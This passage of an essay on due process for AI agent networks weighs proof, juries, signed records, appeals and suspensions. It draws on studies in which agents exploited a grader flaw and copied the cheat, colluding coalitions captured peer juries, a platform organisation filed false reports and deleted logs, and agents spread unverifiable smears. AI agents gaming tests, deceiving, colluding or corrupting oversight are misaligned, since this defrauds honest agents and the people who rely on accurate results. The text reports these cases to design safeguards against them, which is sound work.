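A network can demand proof, convene a jury or allow an appeal before excluding an accused agent. These steps give innocent agents more chances to clear their names, but they also delay the exclusion of guilty agents, which can do more harm in the meantime.

### When nobody acts on true accusations

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows what can happen when accusations have no consequences. Researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library of every proof the grading program had accepted. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected.

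The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, others copied the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had got the remaining 34 problems falsely marked as solved. 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that had at first refused. One decided that the threat of rejection "now appears to be a bluff".

Another 24% objected, although nobody had asked them to police the others. One audited the library and told three peers that the proofs contained no mathematics. A second confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or asked the researchers to strip the cheats of credit. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run ended.

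These accusations were true, and anyone could check them against the library. Yet agents in the network kept dealing with every cheat, which is wrongful inclusion on a large scale. This hurt honest agents, because each problem belonged permanently to whoever submitted a solution first. According to The Next Web, cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

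### Juries of agents

A later Google DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents ways to judge and punish one another. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, in more than 200 simulations covering 37 conditions. Most of the agents ran on Gemini 4 models. Without these powers, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent.

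So these runs had neither wrongful exclusions nor lasting wrongful inclusions. But the facts were unusually easy to establish, because jurors could examine the suspect proof itself. Slow or careless work may leave no such evidence.

The system failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half of it. The coalition could take over juries of peers and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

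A calculation shows why a coalition of about half the network is dangerous. Suppose jurors are picked at random from a large network, a majority decides, and coalition members always vote together.

| Coalition's share of the network | Chance it controls a jury of 5 | Chance it controls a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
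| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect innocent agents from a colluding minority but make a colluding majority more powerful. A coalition can also grow stronger with each conviction. If 50 of 100 agents collude and remove 20 honest ones, their share rises to 62.5%, and their chance of controlling the next jury of 15 rises from 50% to 84%. Even a coalition of 30%, with a 5% chance of success at each trial, has a 64% chance of convicting an innocent agent at least once in 20 trials, so a network should not retry an agent on the same evidence.

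Requiring a unanimous vote to convict helps protect innocent agents, but it also protects guilty ones who collude. When half the network colludes, the coalition fills every seat on a jury of five only 3% of the time, so it would rarely be able to convict an innocent agent. But it would hold at least one seat 97% of the time and could use that seat to block the conviction of its own members.

If jurors come from outside the network and coalition members cannot join that outside group, the coalition's size doesn't matter. The accused then depends on whoever appoints the jurors. A permanent police force has a further weakness because an attacker that corrupts it once can influence every later case.

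Honest jurors can also make the same mistake. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight language models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more alike but did not move closer to the human ratings. A jury of AI agents should therefore vote before its members discuss the case, and a unanimous verdict may be weaker evidence than it seems.

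Jurors' verdicts also depend on what they read. Nine AI judges unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The conferences may have been wrong in some of these cases. But the eight AI reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, and an AI-written case file could similarly omit the fact that would clear the accused.

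### Proof from a signed record

Jurors have less to decide if a reliable record shows what happened. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested such a record in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. The researchers designed the record system themselves, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

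In one experiment, agents could report a crime from anywhere in town. When every action left a signed entry in the record, 36 of 39 reports (92%) succeeded, and the other three matched no crime. When reports depended on witnesses, 21 of 50 (42%) succeeded. In the witness version, the researchers used Australian police data to set the chance that a true report would succeed, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation, so the 42% doesn't measure how reliable AI witnesses are. Reports that matched no crime always failed in both versions, so the comparison shows how a record helps victims but not whether it protects the innocent.

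Even with near-certain proof, an agent could still expect to gain influence from crime. Intimidation earned it 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points.

Another experiment did put innocent agents at risk. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform and judged all reports. When the researchers made that organisation cheat, it ignored crimes by its own agents, deleted them from the log and filed a false report against a member of another organisation every four game hours. It upheld all 55 false reports and rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents.

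The researchers then repeated the cheating in a system where each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the signed record. The cheating organisation claimed to have found the alleged crimes in the record, but an honest organisation had to confirm each one and found no entry, so none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

*Guardrails Between Agents* acknowledges that this result follows from the rules. It is a good argument against letting one party to a dispute control both the evidence and the verdict. But only one of the three organisations was dishonest. If two had colluded against the third, nobody honest would have been left to check accusations against the third's members.

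The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest judge. The two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded, and no agent proposed removing a member of the organisation that cheated. The evidence from this one model suggests that designers can't rely on agents to notice a corrupt court.

A signature can also prove that an agent sent a message, but not whether the message was misleading, and liars can exploit this. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Agents bartered goods and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. The researchers added hostile agents and refined those agents' instructions over six versions.

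Honest agents could dismiss false claims of fact by checking a public ledger of trades. The most damaging attackers therefore cited a real trade and added an accusation about motive that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other when facing these attackers, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made when facing simple cheats. The attackers also flooded the market with bait offers, so the smears may not explain the whole drop.

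A network could refuse to exclude anyone over a charge that no evidence could disprove. This rule would have blocked exclusions based on "bad all round", an entry in the British construction blacklist. It would also block exclusions based on some true complaints, but agents could still act on those privately.

### Making accusers pay

Ng and Shen also tested a complaints court. An agent paid 1 unit to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against the ledger. If the complaint succeeded, the offender paid 5 units and the accuser received 3. If it failed, the accuser paid another 2. A successful complaint therefore earned the accuser a net 2 units and a failed one cost 3, so complaining was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%.

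The ledger recorded the outcome of trades, so most cheated agents should have been confident of winning in court. Yet agents rarely used the court, and Ng and Shen attribute this to the fee and the fine. Honest agents earned an average of 852 units over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 in a market without a court. But the gap had already appeared in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added any cheats. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

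Small fixed charges also do little to deter agents that have a lot to gain from lying. Suppose removing a rival is worth 50 units. Under the court's charges, a false complaint is worth filing if it has even a 6% chance of success. A victim that has lost only a unit or two has much less reason to risk the charge, even though its complaint is true.

Ye and Steinhardt tested penalties that affect a reporter's future influence instead. The table shows how well five rules separated good agents from bad in their three simulated settings, when the bad agents ran on the model trained on bad advice and insecure code. A rule that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random.

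| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Check, and weigh reporters by past accuracy | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

A simple check helped in all three settings, even though a very small language model did the checking. Removing agents whose reports failed the check did worse than chance in the chatbot setting, because honest agents sometimes made mistakes and the checker sometimes rejected accurate reports. The same rule did extremely well when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system, because they filed many false reports and were removed.

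The rule with growing penalties was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It gives each reporter a reliability of

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,f(f+1)/2}$$

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 0.67. The system checks an accusation only when the combined reliability of the accusers reaches 0.67, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone. If *k* is 3, one failed report lowers its reliability to 0.33, and it then needs support from another agent. A second failure lowers it to 0.17. An agent with ten good reports and one failure still has 0.75, so an honest reporter can survive a mistake.

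This rule would handle a persistent liar well, but if a newcomer lied once about an important rival, the accusation would still be considered. The rival would then depend entirely on the checker.

### Notice, reply and appeal

Removal was permanent in all of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, and accused agents could not answer the charge. Notice and a right of reply are still only proposals for AI agents, and the evidence for them is indirect.

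The best reason to hear the accused is that it often has records the accuser lacks. In Chen and colleagues' study of failed jobs, models were worse at identifying the responsible agent when they couldn't see the instructions and messages each agent had received. An accused agent could supply those messages. But it may accept blame for something it didn't do, so a confession should count for little unless the evidence supports it.

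Telling agents they have been accused can put their accusers at risk. In the experiment where agents could report crimes from anywhere, *Guardrails Between Agents* recorded 32 crimes against agents that had reported someone. A platform could show the accused the evidence and withhold the accuser's name, but a job number may identify the client.

Appeals can greatly reduce wrongful exclusions if the second panel judges independently. Suppose a panel convicts 10% of innocent agents and 90% of guilty ones, and everyone it convicts appeals to a second panel with the same accuracy. If the second panel judges independently, both panels convict only 1% of innocent agents and 81% of guilty ones.

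| Procedure | Innocent agents excluded | Guilty agents that escape |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10% | 10% |
| Appeal to an independent panel | 1% | 19% |
| Appeal to a panel that repeats the first verdict half the time, whatever the evidence | 5.5% | 14.5% |

An appeal works less well when both panels tend to make the same mistakes. Two panels built on the same language model and reading the same file would probably resemble the case in the last row. An appeal should therefore change something, such as the model, the evidence or the person in charge. Having a human hear appeals would do this, though people are slow and may defer to the first verdict.

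The table also shows that an independent appeal nearly doubles the number of guilty agents that escape. Accusers could have a right of appeal too, but that would expose innocent agents to a second trial.

### Milder penalties and a way back

A network that can't avoid convicting some innocent agents can at least reduce the harm from those mistakes. Ng and Shen tested graded penalties in their market. An automatic regulator checked the previous five rounds for signs of misconduct. An agent it flagged got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, and finally a three-round suspension. The agent's penalty level fell after two clean rounds.

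Under these rules, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 units over the whole run, or about 6.4 a round. An innocent agent would therefore lose around 19 units from a three-round suspension and about 970 from permanent exclusion after round 50. Average earnings were 7% higher than in the market without penalties, and the gains were more evenly shared than under any other system tested. However, each system was run only once, so the 7% difference could easily be chance, and the study has no count of how many innocent agents the regulator punished.

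One of the regulator's rules looks dangerous for an innocent agent. The regulator treated two things as signs of misconduct: cheating in more than 40% of trades and completing fewer than two trades in five rounds. If others refused to deal with an agent because of a false rumour, the regulator could fine and then suspend it for trading too little, without anyone having proved the rumour. A safer rule would count only what an agent did in the dealings it was offered.

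*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes penalties that partners apply themselves. Once someone has verified a breach, each partner would restrict its dealings with the offender, in proportion to the breach, until the offender had put things right. An innocent agent might be unable to do this, because it has nothing to put right. A penalty with a fixed end date avoids this problem.

It is uncertain whether milder penalties also improve behaviour. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes what an agent does next. In the *Guardrails Between Agents* experiment with reports from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within one game hour. But the agent with 54 sanctions was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", so this was a hard test of whether sanctions work.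 People in Feinberg, Willer and Schultz's experiment behaved better after a temporary exclusion, but this may not apply to agents whose instructions stay the same.

A suspension that expires also gives an agent the chance to produce new evidence, which it can't do while nobody will deal with it. But partners may keep refusing it after the suspension ends. A trial period could help. In the running example, 45 of 1,000 strangers are excluded because each has two bad reports, and 9 of those 45 are reliable. Suppose the network offers each of the 45 a trial of two small jobs and readmits those that complete both successfully.

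About 7 of the 9 reliable agents would return, along with 6 of the 36 unreliable ones. If each trial stops at the first failure, the trials would produce about 32 failed jobs. That would be reasonable for low-stakes test jobs with known answers but not for real work with serious consequences. Attempts also need a limit, because 58% of the unreliable agents would pass at least once in five tries. This calculation assumes that agents behave the same way during a trial as afterwards. A dishonest agent could do good work until it was readmitted, so trials suit accusations of incompetence better than those of fraud.

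### What offenders do in the meantime

The main objection to all these procedures is that offenders remain free while others deliberate. In the first Google DeepMind experiment, the cheats would have claimed every remaining problem before a jury that took half an hour reached its verdict. Delay can also make a warning less effective. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that honest agents' warnings about a cheat worked before the system accepted the cheating work but largely failed afterwards.

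Delaying disputed work while the case against an agent is still open can partly protect an innocent agent, which would lose some time but keep its place in the network. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. If a cheat is accepted anyway, a later correction can still help, since a single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. Rejection alone was less effective, and many agents that saw a rejected cheat in the shared record still cheated. It may therefore be safer to also hide disputed work from other agents.

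Trades can have similar protection. In the most successful version of Ng and Shen's market, two agents could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which made sure that both sides delivered. Honest agents used the mediator for many of their trades and earned an average of 1,556 units, 29% more than in the market without formal rules. Their earnings rose even as the researchers added more cheats. The mediator didn't need to decide who was honest, so an accused agent could have kept trading while a jury considered its case.

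*Guardrails Between Agents* went further by blocking the harmful actions themselves. Across 18 runs, its shared record blocked all 341 attempted crimes. This works only for harms a designer can specify in advance. The system could block theft, but it could not block a misleading message or assess whether a report was poorly written.

Where such protections aren't possible, a network may need to suspend an accused agent before reaching a verdict. In the running example, an agent with one bad report has a 30% chance of failing its next job. Suspending it makes sense if a failed job loses more than about 2.3 times what a successful one gains. A credible report of theft might meet that standard, while a report of slow work usually wouldn't.

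A temporary suspension needs an automatic end date, or an accuser could exclude a rival by keeping the case open. It also needs a limit on repeat suspensions. If every complaint suspended an agent for an hour, a liar could keep it out of work by filing a new complaint each hour, without ever winning a case.
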